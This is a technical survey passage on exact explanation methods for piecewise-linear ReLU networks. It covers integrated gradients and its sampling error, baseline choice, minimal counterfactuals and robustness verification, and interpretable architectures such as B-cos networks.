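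In the follow-up paper *SyReNN*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) timed the search on 100 lines in each of three convolutional networks. It took 20.8 seconds for the smallest network and 615.5 seconds for the largest, or about 0.2 and 6 seconds per line. For networks built for ImageNet, they report run times of more than an hour, mostly because of very large max-pooling layers, and storing the hidden values at every breakpoint often takes hundreds of gigabytes of memory.

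The method also fails if part of the line runs along a boundary instead of crossing it. On the line from (0, 0) to (2, 2), the example's second unit has a pre-activation of exactly zero. The slope past (0.5, 0.5) is (1, 3) on one side of the line and (2, 2) on the other, so the scores could be 1.5 and 4.5, or 3 and 3. Both pairs sum to the correct difference of 6. Software returns one of them, depending on its convention for the slope of a ReLU at zero. A randomly chosen baseline almost never causes this problem, but a baseline of zero can cause it when two features have equal values.

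### How much error sampling adds

Most software estimates the integral by averaging the gradient at m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to estimate it within 5%. They advise checking that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) and increasing m if they don't.

Sotoudeh and Thakur used exact scores to test this advice on three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR10. For each test image, they started from a black baseline and used enough points for the sum to be approximately correct. The approximate scores still had mean relative errors of 24.95%, 24.05% and 45.34%.

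A correct sum can hide such errors because they cancel. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in the sum equals the numerical error of the integral for all the features together, so it doesn't bound the error for any one of them. Consider

f = x1 − ReLU(x1 − 0.5) + ReLU(x2 − 0.5)

on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The output depends on x1 in the first half and on x2 in the second, so each feature deserves a score of 0.5. A single sample at (1, 1) gives scores of 0 and 1. They sum to exactly the right total, so the check would accept them.

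Sotoudeh and Thakur then counted how many samples the left, right and trapezoidal rules each needed to come within 5% of the exact scores. The left rule samples the start of each interval, the right rule samples the end, and the trapezoidal rule averages the two.

| Network | Gradients for the exact scores | Left rule | Right rule | Trapezoidal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2,583 | 137 | 139 | 92 |
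| Medium | 3,579 | 150 | 148 | 92 |
| Large | 14,065 | 269 | 278 | 223 |

The averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples, so they understate the number needed for a whole test set. The trapezoidal rule was better than the others on average, though it was less accurate on some images in every network. Sotoudeh and Thakur say that the official integrated-gradients software adopted it because of their findings.

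An estimate can also be accurate by luck. With the right-endpoint rule and a baseline of (0, 0), five samples give exactly 1.2 and 1.8 in the example, because three of the five fall beyond 0.4. Four samples give scores 25% too high, and six give scores 11% too high. Sotoudeh and Thakur saw the same pattern in their networks, so they required the error to stay below 5% with up to five additional samples.

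*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) spaces the sample points unevenly to reduce an upper bound on the error. The derivation of this bound uses the rate at which the gradient changes along the line. In a ReLU network, that rate is zero inside each piece and undefined at the jumps between pieces, so the bound doesn't apply directly. With m evenly spaced samples, the error in a feature's attribution is at most the size of the feature's change from baseline to input, times the sum of the sizes of the jumps in the output's slope with respect to that feature, divided by m.

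Sampling can therefore need a lot of computation too. One calculation for a language model in *XU-RS* (2026) compared a prompt with 128 references and needed 73,216 gradients, using 2,048 points each for five references and 512 each for the rest. For a small piecewise-linear network, computing the exact scores is simpler. For a larger one, Sotoudeh and Thakur suggest running ExactLine on a test set to learn how many samples give the accuracy you want.

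### Choosing the baseline

Exact computation removes the numerical error but leaves the choice of baseline open. Four of the baselines below have the same output, 0.5, so in each case there is a difference of 3 to explain at (2, 1):

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Credit to x1 | Credit to x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| (2, 0) | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
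| (0, 1) | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero that also conveys an absence of signal, such as a black image. The table shows why the output alone is not enough to choose a baseline. But with a black baseline, black pixels in the photograph always get a score of zero, even if the network recognizes an animal by its black fur.

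One reply is that a baseline makes the question explicit, and *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also notes this advantage. Asking why an applicant scored higher than another applicant is different from asking why they scored higher than the average, so the answers should differ. Integrated gradients also avoids a problem with gradient × input, whose scores can change when someone moves a feature's zero point. If the baseline moves with the data, the differences x_i − x_i′ stay the same, and so do the integrated gradients scores.

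This reply works well when the user has a particular comparison in mind. In medicine, *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes comparing a patient's data with a version of the same data as it would look without the disease. If that version is perfect, only the features that the disease changed can receive credit. But someone has to generate it, and the scores got gradually worse as the baseline moved from the ideal toward all zeros.

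If there is no natural baseline, you can average the scores over many baselines. Expected Gradients does this, usually with baselines drawn from the data (*FRInGe*, 2026). The result then depends less on any single baseline, but it still depends on the data set the baselines come from.

Some complaints about baselines come from asking a question that the chosen endpoints can't answer. In an example from *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), a ReLU stays off along the whole line and the output is zero at both ends. Every score is therefore zero, which the paper counts as a failure, but there is no difference in output to explain. A user who wants to know what would turn the unit on needs a different endpoint.

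### Unrealistic points and other paths

The line between two realistic inputs can pass through unrealistic ones. The midpoint between two photographs is a double exposure, and the midpoint between a black image and a photograph is a dimmed photograph. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the early part of a line from a zero baseline often lies outside the training data, where the data doesn't constrain the gradients, but these gradients still count toward the scores.

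The network responds to those points as the gradients describe, so the scores correctly account for the difference in output. They may still be a bad guide to how it treats realistic inputs. Because the sum is finite, you can list the credit from each piece and see how much comes from unrealistic inputs. In the example, all the credit for the line from (0, 0) comes from its last 60%. If most of the credit for a photograph came from images too dark to recognize, that would be a reason to choose another baseline.

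Another remedy is to follow a different path. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) connects the baseline to the input through observed data points. According to its analysis, staying close to the data does not by itself guarantee a smaller numerical error. The finite sum also works if the path consists of straight segments, but changing the path can change the scores even if both ends stay the same.

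In the example, you can go from (0, 0) to (2, 1) by changing one feature at a time. If x1 changes first, the output stays at 0.5 until x2 changes, so x2 gets all 3 units of credit. If x2 changes first, x1 gets all 3. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory, averages each feature's credit over every order and gives each feature 1.5. The straight line gives 1.2 and 1.8. All these results are complete, so choosing among them requires another argument.

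### Do the axioms single out one method?

Sundararajan and colleagues chose the straight line by listing properties, or *axioms*, that an attribution method should have. Besides completeness, these include:

- *Implementation invariance:* two networks that compute the same function get the same scores.
- *Linearity:* the scores for a weighted sum of two networks are the weighted sum of their scores.
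- *Dummy:* a feature that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
- *Symmetry preservation:* if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values at the input and at the baseline, they get equal scores.

They claimed that only *path methods*, which integrate the gradient along some path, satisfy the first three axioms and completeness, and that only the straight line also preserves symmetry. Later work found counterexamples to both claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that the symmetry axiom applies only if the two features have equal values. A path can therefore be straight in those cases and bend in all others.

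Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repair the argument by adding *affine scale invariance*, which requires that changing a feature's units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, leave the scores unchanged. The path must then have the same shape for every input and baseline. Among paths along which no feature reverses direction, only the straight line gives scores that satisfy both this requirement and symmetry.

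Their other characterizations don't assume a path method. One adds *proportionality*: if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, each score must be proportional to the feature's value. Another is based on products of powers. For (x1 − x1′)^100 × (x2 − x2′), integrated gradients gives x1 a share of 100/101, in proportion to its exponent, while the Shapley value gives each feature half. Most of the results cover ReLU networks directly wherever the integral exists. The result about powers covers only smooth functions, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that if you replace each ReLU with an increasingly close smooth approximation, the scores converge to those of the ReLU network, provided the line doesn't run along a boundary.

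These theorems show which axioms someone has to accept to prefer integrated gradients, and the ones that set it apart from other methods are open to dispute. For min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients credits x1 with the whole output because x1 is smaller all along the line. The Shapley value splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining networks, and they think it unlikely that a single best method exists. All the theorems also take the baseline as given, so they can't be used to choose among the rows of the table above.

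Some practical evidence suggests that the scores are useful. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method to a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule received identical scores although they had different neighbors. This led them to a flaw in the architecture, which had not fully combined the information about atoms with the information about their bonds. The scores would be useful for this kind of debugging even if other methods also satisfied the axioms.

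### Starting from regions instead of axioms

Taimeskhanov and Garreau object that the axioms are too restrictive. They prove that if a method satisfies completeness, linearity, the dummy property and a continuity condition, its scores equal a gradient times x − x′ plus a remainder, which is small if the function's second derivatives are small. They conclude that all such methods can behave like gradient × input and share its faults.

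This conclusion is too strong for ReLU networks. Taimeskhanov and Garreau extend the theorem to them by smoothing the network and then reducing the smoothing. As the smoothing shrinks, the second derivatives at the boundaries and the bound on the remainder both grow without limit. In the example with the baseline (3, 1), multiplying the slope at (2, 1) by the change in x1 gives −1, whereas integrated gradients gives 1. Hesse and colleagues also found large differences between gradient × input and integrated gradients in ordinary networks with biases.

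Their alternative keeps only linearity and a form of continuity. They start with functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, for which they think it is easier to decide what score each feature should get. Any continuous function on a bounded range can be approximated by a weighted sum of these functions, so linearity and continuity extend the scores to a whole network. Choosing the scores for the boxes amounts to choosing how much weight each part of the input space gets.

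One simple way to score a feature, which needs no baseline, is to average the output while that feature keeps its value and the others vary uniformly over their ranges. For a piecewise-affine network, this average has an exact formula, because the average of an affine function over a region is its value at the region's center of mass. The formula adds up these values, each weighted by its region's share of the volume.

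Suppose x1 ranges from 0 to 2 and x2 from 0 to 1. To score x2 at (2, 1), we hold x2 at 1 and vary x1. The output is 2x1 + 0.5 up to x1 = 1 and x1 + 1.5 after that. The score is the average of the values at the centers of the two pieces, 1.5 and 3, which is 2.25. The same calculation gives x1 a score of 2.

These scores are average outputs, so they don't sum to 3.5, the output at (2, 1), or to any difference from a baseline. With these weights, a feature that the network ignores gets the network's average output instead of zero. The user also has to choose the ranges and weights, which replace the baseline as the arbitrary part of the method.

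## Finding the smallest change that alters the decision

Attribution methods explain the difference between two inputs that someone has already chosen. A rejected loan applicant has only one input, their own application, and wants to know what would have to change for the bank to approve it. A *counterfactual* is a changed input that receives a different, specified decision. It is minimal if no closer input receives that decision.

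Within one region, a short formula based on the exact affine map gives the smallest change that alters the decision. It is difficult to rule out a closer input in another region that also changes the decision.

### Projecting onto the decision boundary

Suppose the decision changes when the logit f reaches a threshold t. In a region with slope w, the affine map equals t on a hyperplane. As with the distance to a region boundary, the shortest way there from the input x is along the slope, so the closest point is

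x* = x + (t − f(x)) · w / ‖w‖²,

at a distance of |t − f(x)| / ‖w‖. Moving from x to x* is called *projection* onto the hyperplane.

With several classes, w is the difference between two classes' rows of the slope, f is the difference between their logits, and t is 0. If a change to any other class counts, you compute the distance for each one and take the smallest.

Other measures of distance favor different changes. If the total of the absolute changes matters, it is cheapest to change only the feature with the steepest slope. If the largest single change matters, every feature should move by the same amount in its helpful direction. To keep a feature fixed, set its slope to zero in the formula. For the example network at (2, 1), where f = 3.5 and the slope is (1, 3), these are the smallest changes that bring f down to 3:

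| What to minimize | Distance | New input |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.5/√10 = 0.158 | (1.95, 0.85) |
| Total of the absolute changes | 0.5/3 = 0.167 | (2, 0.833) |
| Largest single change | 0.5/4 = 0.125 | (1.875, 0.875) |
| Euclidean distance, with x2 fixed | 0.5/1 = 0.5 | (1.5, 1) |

When features have limited ranges, finding the smallest change means solving a small optimization problem instead of applying the formula, because the other features have to change more once one reaches its limit. The projected point also lies exactly on the threshold, where rounding can produce either decision, so software usually moves the point slightly past it.

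### When the nearest point in the region is the nearest anywhere

The formula assumes the map holds all the way to x*. *DASH* (Pal, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the segment from x to x* stays in one region, the network's output at x* is exactly the target. This makes x* a valid counterfactual, but a closer one could exist in another region.

If x* is no farther from the original input than the nearest region boundary, every closer input follows the same affine map. No closer input reaches t on that map, so the projection x* is the global minimum. Both distances must use the same metric.

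Three thresholds for the input (2, 1), whose nearest boundary is 0.5 away, show what can happen.

For f = 3, the projection is (1.95, 0.85), at a distance of 0.158. This is less than 0.5, so it is the global minimum and no other region needs checking.

For **f = 1**, the projection is (1.75, 0.25), at a distance of 0.791. It satisfies the region's inequalities, so it is a valid counterfactual, but so far we know only that the minimum distance is between 0.5 and 0.791. The boundaries x1 = 2.5 and x1 = x2 are closer than 0.791, at 0.5 and 0.707. Beyond x1 = 2.5, the map is −3x1 + 3x2 + 8.5, and the closest input where it gives 1 is (2.75, 0.25), 1.06 away. Beyond x1 = x2, the map is 2x1 + 2x2 − 1.5, and the closest such input is (0.625, 0.625), 1.43 away. No other boundaries lie within 0.791, so (1.75, 0.25) is the global minimum.

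**f = 9.** The formula proposes (2.55, 2.65), which is outside the region, and the network's output there is 8.5 instead of 9. In fact, no input reaches 9. If a1 is zero, f is at most 0.5. Otherwise a1 = 2h1 − h2, and since a2 is never less than h1 + h2 − 4,

f ≤ (2h1 − h2) − 2(h1 + h2 − 4) + 0.5 = 8.5 − 3h2 ≤ 8.5.

### Searching outward through the regions

*GeoCert*, an algorithm by Jordan, Lewis and Dimakis (2019) in *Provable Certificates for Adversarial Examples*, automates the checks in the second case. It keeps a list of the flat sides, or *facets*, of the regions it has visited, in order of their distance from the input:

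1. Compute the distance from the input to each facet of its region. For Euclidean distance, this takes one quadratic program per facet, a standard kind of optimization problem that computers solve quickly.
2. Take the nearest facet off the list.
3. If the facet is part of the decision boundary, stop. Its nearest point is the minimal counterfactual.
4. Otherwise, add the facets of the region on its other side to the list and go back to step 2.

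For f = 1, the facets come off the list at distances 0.5, 0.707 and 0.791, and the third is on the decision boundary. Each distance is a proven lower bound on the smallest change that alters the decision, so the search still gives a guarantee if it stops early. Jordan and colleagues also start from a bound on how fast the network's output can change, which lets the search skip directions where the decision boundary must be far away.

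On two networks that distinguish handwritten 1s from 7s, GeoCert found the same distances as a mixed-integer solver, which handles all the gates in a single optimization problem. Results were averaged over 128 images.

| Hidden units | Distance measured by | GeoCert | Mixed-integer solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Largest single change | 4.0 s | 0.7 s |
| 40 | Euclidean distance | 21.9 s | 5.8 s |
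| 70 | Largest single change | 1.3 s | 0.9 s |
| 70 | Euclidean distance | 4.8 s | 4.0 s |

On a network with three hidden layers of 20 units, neither GeoCert nor the solver finished within five minutes. By then, GeoCert had proved higher lower bounds on the distance, such as 2.25 against 2.0 for one image, partly because the solver tested only the distances 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on.

Several methods reduce the computation per region. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2020) uses projections that run in parallel on a graphics processor. Projecting onto a facet's whole hyperplane needs no quadratic program, and the distance to the hyperplane never exceeds the distance to the facet, so it can safely be used to exclude regions. Like AffineLens, *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (Xu, Vaughan and colleagues,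 2021) visits every region in a bounded area. It visits them in order of the number of boundaries crossed.

The number of regions is a bigger obstacle than the time spent on each. The PICE method computes all of a network's regions and then derives exact counterfactuals from them. According to *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (2026), this is generally infeasible even for small networks. A faster version is not exact, but it provides a lower bound on the probability that its explanation is accurate.

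### Letting a solver choose the gates

A mixed-integer program is an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode a ReLU network this way, give each unit a gate variable g that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's pre-activation z is known to lie between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then its output h has to satisfy

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·g and h ≤ z − l(1 − g).

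With g = 0, the first and third conditions force h to be 0, and the second then requires z to be zero or negative. With g = 1, the second and fourth conditions force h to equal z, and the first requires z to be zero or positive. These are exactly the two states of a ReLU. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) uses this encoding. The solver minimizes the distance from the input, subject to these conditions and the required decision.

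The solver first lets each gate take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easy to solve and gives a lower bound on the distance to the nearest counterfactual. It then fixes gates at 0 or 1, one at a time, and abandons any branch whose lower bound exceeds the distance to the closest counterfactual found so far, so it doesn't try every combination of gates.

Tight values of l and u make the search much smaller. Suppose we look for counterfactuals within 0.791 of (2, 1) in the example. Then x1 is between 1.209 and 2.791, and x2 is between 0.209 and 1.791. The first unit's pre-activation, x1 + x2 − 1, stays between 0.418 and 3.582, so the unit is always on and needs no gate variable. Simple bounds leave the other three units undecided, so eight of the 16 possible patterns remain.

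The same effect let Tjeng and colleagues handle a network with 107,496 ReLUs. They tested whether changing each color value by at most 8/255 could alter the classification of a small photograph. The solver took about 15 seconds per image on average and reached its 20-minute limit on only 0.31% of images. Solving time depended more on the number of undecided gates than on the size of the network. Two digit classifiers each had 4,804 ReLUs but were trained differently. The one with about 121 undecided gates per image took 3.5 seconds, and the one with about 546 took 136 seconds.

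Those experiments searched within a small distance fixed in advance. Finding the smallest distance is harder because the solver can't restrict the input as tightly at the start. *Partition-based formulations for mixed-integer optimization of trained ReLU neural networks* (2021) reports that only its smaller digit networks were manageable for this task. One workaround is to start with a tiny distance, double it until a counterfactual appears, and then repeatedly halve the interval that contains the minimum.

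The doubling strategy comes from work on loans and similar decisions. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019) introduced MACE, which translates the model, the distance and any constraints into one logical formula. A solver then checks whether a counterfactual exists within a given distance, and MACE repeats the check with different distances to find the nearest one. In *Scaling Guarantees for Nearest Counterfactual Explanations* (2020), Mohammadi, Karimi and colleagues point out that this solver might never finish, even for a network with 20 units. They replaced it with mixed-integer programs, which ran much faster on networks of that size and solved problems using Euclidean distance that MACE could not.

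Pal and colleagues ran two of Mohammadi and colleagues' programs on credit, income and criminal-justice data, using networks with two, four or eight layers of 64 units each. At least one program certified the minimum within 60 seconds in 3,448 of 5,400 cases (about 64%). *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports extracting all 3,755 of its explanations of ReLU networks, with average times between 0.06 and 0.31 seconds for three kinds of explanation. It measures an explanation's size by counting features, so these times don't carry over directly to finding the nearest input.

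### Why some cases take so long

Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* that determining whether a ReLU network's decision changes anywhere within a given distance of an input is NP-complete. So no polynomial-time algorithm can do this for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

The proof works because a ReLU network can compute any Boolean formula, a statement built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not". Given a formula, you can build a network whose decision changes near a chosen input only if some assignment of the variables makes the formula true. A fast way to find counterfactuals would then also quickly determine whether such an assignment exists, which is a standard NP-complete problem.

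The difficulty remains in shallow networks. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that a closely related problem, deciding whether any permitted input produces a permitted output, is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer.

Approximating the minimum is also hard in the worst case. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) proves that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a counterfactual within a factor of 2^(p(n)) of the minimum distance, where n is the network's size and p is any polynomial. This holds even for simple networks.

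These theorems concern networks that someone could construct, and trained networks may be much easier. Only experiments can show how well fast methods work on trained networks.

### Repeated projection and its errors

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a fast method that projects the input onto the decision hyperplane of the current affine map and checks the network's decision at the new point. If the decision hasn't changed, the method computes the affine map at that point and projects again.

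For a network with one affine map, DeepFool's first step finds the smallest change. With more regions, it can stop at a valid counterfactual that isn't the closest. In the example, the search starts at (2.4, 1), where f = 3.9, and the target is f = 1. The first projection gives (2.11, 0.13), which is in the same region and has the target output, so DeepFool stops there, at a distance of 0.917 from the start and with a lower x1. The closest counterfactual is (2.95, 0.45), across the boundary at x1 = 2.5, which is 0.778 from the start and requires raising x1 instead.

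Fast methods can also fail without showing whether a solution exists. If you use DeepFool to raise f from 3.5 to 9, its first step reaches (2.55, 2.65), where the slope is zero, and the projection formula then divides by zero. An exact solver can prove that the target is impossible.

In experiments, the gap between fast and exact methods depends heavily on the fast method used. GeoCert found Euclidean distances that were 31.6% shorter on average than those from the attack of Carlini and Wagner, long a standard way to find adversarial examples. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, improved on the same attack by up to 9% by optimizing directly over linear regions. Marro and Lombardi ran seven attacks on small networks for digits and photographs and kept the shortest distance found for each image. These distances overestimated the exact ones by only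 2.04% to 4.65% on average.

DASH, the method of Pal and colleagues, combines projections from many regions with changes to single features. It found a valid counterfactual in all 3,448 cases where the minimum was certified, and came within 1% of that minimum in 82.7% of them. Its median search time over all tabular cases was 0.061 seconds. DeepFool, one of the methods they compared it with, mostly returned inputs that changed the decision but broke the rules about which features could change. DeepFool was designed for images, where such rules rarely matter.

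All these gaps were measured on cases that an exact solver could finish. The unfinished cases probably include the most complicated arrangements of regions, where a fast method may also do worse. The small gaps are therefore weak evidence about larger networks.

### When the nearest change is not useful

For an image classifier, the minimal counterfactual usually looks the same as the original picture. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) argues that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent but differ in what the changes mean to people. People can understand "You would have been approved with a higher income", but not a list of tiny pixel changes. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which common methods for finding them give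 the same answer.

A better search can't solve this problem and may make it worse, because smaller changes are harder to see. The problem takes another form in tabular data, where the nearest input that changes the decision may describe a person who is younger than the applicant, belongs to two mutually exclusive categories, or has a combination of features that no real person has.

Constraints can limit the search to counterfactuals that are *plausible*, meaning the new input could exist, and *actionable*, meaning the person could make the change. Mohammadi and colleagues draw this distinction, and both requirements fit into a mixed-integer program. The program represents a feature with k categories as k binary variables that sum to 1, and it allows age only to increase. It can also require each new counterfactual to differ from earlier ones by a minimum distance, which gives the applicant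 several options. *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations* (Russell, 2019) handles features that can be either an ordinary number or one of several special codes.

Constraints can change which features move and in which direction. In the example, the nearest input to (2, 1) with f = 1 is (1.75, 0.25), which lowers both features. If x2 can't change, the nearest is (3.5, 1), which raises x1 by 1.5. If x1 also can't increase, the nearest is (0.25, 1), which lowers x1 by 1.75. With x2 fixed, the projection formula gives a decrease in x1 of 2.5, which is 0.75 too far, because the slope of f changes along the way.

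A minimal counterfactual is also fragile. An applicant who raises their income to exactly the required level could fall short because of a small error in another feature. *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization* (2023) presents a method for finding a counterfactual that stays valid under small changes to its features. Within one affine region this is easy to compute, because protecting against changes of up to ρ moves the target hyperplane ρ farther away. For f = 3 in the example and ρ = 0.1, the distance rises from 0.158 to 0.258, and the new input is about (1.92, 0.76).

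None of these constraints guarantees that the result is realistic. Someone has to define what counts as plausible, and rules about single features don't capture how features depend on each other. If a higher income usually comes with longer employment, a counterfactual that changes only income may satisfy every rule and still describe an unlikely applicant. Which counterfactual is closest also depends on how the features are scaled.

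### Failures of the search and properties of the network

Exact methods have the advantage of ruling out a failed search as the cause of a bad recommendation. When a fast method recommends an odd or very large change, the search may have missed a closer counterfactual, or none may exist. If an exact method recommends the same change, no closer counterfactual satisfies the stated constraints, so the problem must lie in the network, the constraints or the distance measure.

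This matters most when someone relies on the absence of a counterfactual. Tjeng and colleagues tested a digit classifier against changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. A strong gradient-based attack found misclassified versions of 39.22% of the test images, counting those the network already got wrong. Such versions actually existed for 48.98% of the images, so the attack alone would have made the network look more robust than it was.

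Exact distances can also provide evidence that a defense works. Many earlier defenses had seemed to work only because existing attacks failed to find the remaining adversarial examples. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (2017) used exact distances to study adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples to make it more robust. On small digit-classification networks, the distances established that adversarial training had increased robustness against any attack, including future ones.

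The guarantee depends on the solver's arithmetic. Mohammadi and colleagues found that numerical errors in larger networks caused some searches to fail and others to return distances that were too large. Running the proposed counterfactual through the original network shows whether it changes the decision, but checking whether it is the closest is harder. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest comparing the results of their two mixed-integer programs, one of which gave more stable distances.

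## Building networks whose linear maps people can read

The exact slope of an image classifier has one number for every color value in the picture, and these numbers often look like noise when displayed as an image. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022) observe in *B-cos Networks* that such maps summarize a network accurately but are hard to interpret, and that explanations that look better have often been less faithful to the network. They and others therefore change the network itself so that the linear map it applies is readable.

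### Sparse and non-negative weights

The simplest change is to constrain the weights of an ordinary ReLU network. Chu and colleagues retrained their small clothing classifiers with non-negative weights and pushed many of the weights to zero. In such a network, brightening a pixel can never lower a class's logit, so the picture of a class's slope shows only pixels that raise its logit when brightened. Sparsity reduces the number of pixels in the picture.

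For coats and pullovers, test accuracy was 0.867 with the constraints and 0.868 without them. The constraints reduced the number of regions containing training images from 23 to 18, and from 78 to 3 for ankle boots and bags. They lowered the test accuracy of a logistic regression more, from 0.839 to 0.698 on coats and pullovers. A two-class logistic regression has one weight per pixel, so without negative weights no pixel can count in favor of the second class. The network avoids this problem because it has a separate logit for each class.

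Chu and colleagues call the unconstrained maps cluttered. The constrained maps highlighted the collar and breast of coats and the shoulders of pullovers, and suggested why the network made some errors. For example, it mistook one pullover for a coat because the white collar matched the coat map and the dark shoulders did not match the main features of the pullover map.

Only the researchers judged how readable these maps were. The decision also depends on the difference between the two classes' slopes, which again contains negative values. The constrained networks were almost linear classifiers, which makes a readable map much easier to get.

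### Letting the weights depend on the input

Photographs usually need more than one linear map. In 2018, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed *self-explaining neural networks*, which compute their output as a weighted sum of input features, with weights that depend on the input. Multiplying each feature by its weight gives its contribution to the output. The accuracy of these networks was low at first. In *Convolutional Dynamic Alignment Networks for Interpretable Classifications*, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2021) cite an accuracy of 78.5% for them on CIFAR10, where a standard ResNet-56 reaches 93.6%.

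A *dynamic-linear network* has the output W(x)x, a matrix that depends on the input multiplied by the input, with no offset. A bias-free ReLU network already has this form, so the form alone doesn't make the matrix readable. Böhle and colleagues therefore designed the CoDA-Net, whose units produce their largest outputs when their weights point in the same direction as their input. Each unit outputs w(x)·x, where

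w(x) = g(Mx + b)

and g rescales the vector to a length of at most 1. The output therefore can't exceed the length of x, and training that pushes it up has to turn w(x) toward x.

If M could be any matrix, the unit could copy its input, and readers could learn nothing from its weights about what it had learned. Böhle and colleagues prevent this by giving M a low rank, which restricts the unit to combinations of a few patterns. When they trained a rank-3 unit on noisy copies of three handwritten digits, M encoded the three digits without the noise.

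A small CoDA-Net reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR10, and a larger one reached 96.5% with extra data augmentation. But CoDA-Nets took much longer to train than standard networks, and Böhle and colleagues had no results for the full ImageNet data set.

### The B-cos unit

The B-cos unit, which Böhle and colleagues introduced a year later, creates a similar pressure with ordinary stored weights. For an input x and a weight vector w of length 1, it outputs

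B-cos(x; w) = (w·x) × |cos(x, w)|^(B−1),

where cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The designer chooses the number B, usually 2. With B = 1 the unit is linear. With a larger B, the second factor shrinks the output when the input and the weights point in different directions. At an angle of 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so the output is half of its maximum if B = 1 and a quarter if B = 2.

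For w = (0.6, 0.8), B = 2 and the input (2, 1), the inner product is 2, the length of the input is √5, and the cosine is 2/√5 = 0.894. The output is 2 × 0.894 = 1.789.

With weights of length 1, the largest possible output for this input is the input's length, 2.236, which requires the weights to point in exactly the same direction as the input. Lengthening an ordinary unit's weights can raise its output, but a B-cos unit's weights must turn toward the input to have that effect. A network of B-cos units gives its largest possible output only if every unit's weights are aligned with that unit's input.

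Training therefore needs a loss that rewards large outputs. B-cos networks use binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and pushes the correct class's logit up and the others down. Because the same weights must work for many images, they align with patterns typical of a class.

Limiting the length of the weights would not be enough by itself, because the best weights for a linear classifier also depend on what the target class must be distinguished from. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (Böhle, Singh and colleagues, 2023) compared two problems with the same target cluster but different distractors. With B = 1, the best weights for the two problems pointed in clearly different directions, but with a high B, they pointed toward the target cluster in both.

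### From one unit to a whole network

A B-cos unit multiplies its weights by |cos(x, w)|^(B−1), much as a ReLU multiplies its pre-activation by a gate, but this factor can take any value from 0 to 1. Multiplying each row of a layer's weight matrix by its unit's factor gives a matrix W̃, and the product over all layers is

W(x) = W̃(L) ⋯ W̃(2) W̃(1).

The network's output is W(x)x. With B above 1 the units are already nonlinear, so the network can work without ReLUs.

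Böhle and colleagues removed all biases from their convolutional networks, including the constants in normalization layers, so that the contributions would add up to the logit. In small CIFAR10 networks with batch normalization that kept the constants, the constants accounted for most of the difference between the two highest logits.

They also gave each pixel six values instead of three: r, g, b, 1 − r, 1 − g and 1 − b. With the usual three values, a black pixel is all zeros and can't contribute to the output. The six values always sum to 3, so black pixels can contribute too. They also allow W(x) to be displayed in color, because each color has its own direction. Alignment fixes the direction of a pixel's weights but not their length, and with three values a nearly black pixel (0.001, 0, 0) points in the same direction as pure red.

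Some networks still used the edges of the image as a substitute for biases. The edges contributed strongly to every class's logit, and the object then contributed negatively to the wrong classes. The maps showed this correctly, but they were hard to read. Böhle and colleagues changed the training target for wrong classes from 0 to 1/C, where C is the number of classes, so that very negative logits no longer lowered the loss. After retraining, the maps concentrated on the objects.

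### Two exact splits that disagree

In the one-unit example, multiplying the stored weights by the factor 0.894 gives the dynamic weights (0.537, 0.716). Multiplying each dynamic weight by its entry in the input (2, 1) gives contributions of 1.073 from x1 and 0.716 from x2, which sum to the output.

Gradient × input divides the output between the inputs differently, because the gradient also accounts for how the cosine changes with the input. When w·x is positive and B = 2, the output is (w·x)²/‖x‖, and its gradient at (2, 1) is (0.358, 1.073). The attributions are now 0.716 and 1.073, which reverses the ranking of the two inputs. They still sum to 1.789, by Euler's identity, because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

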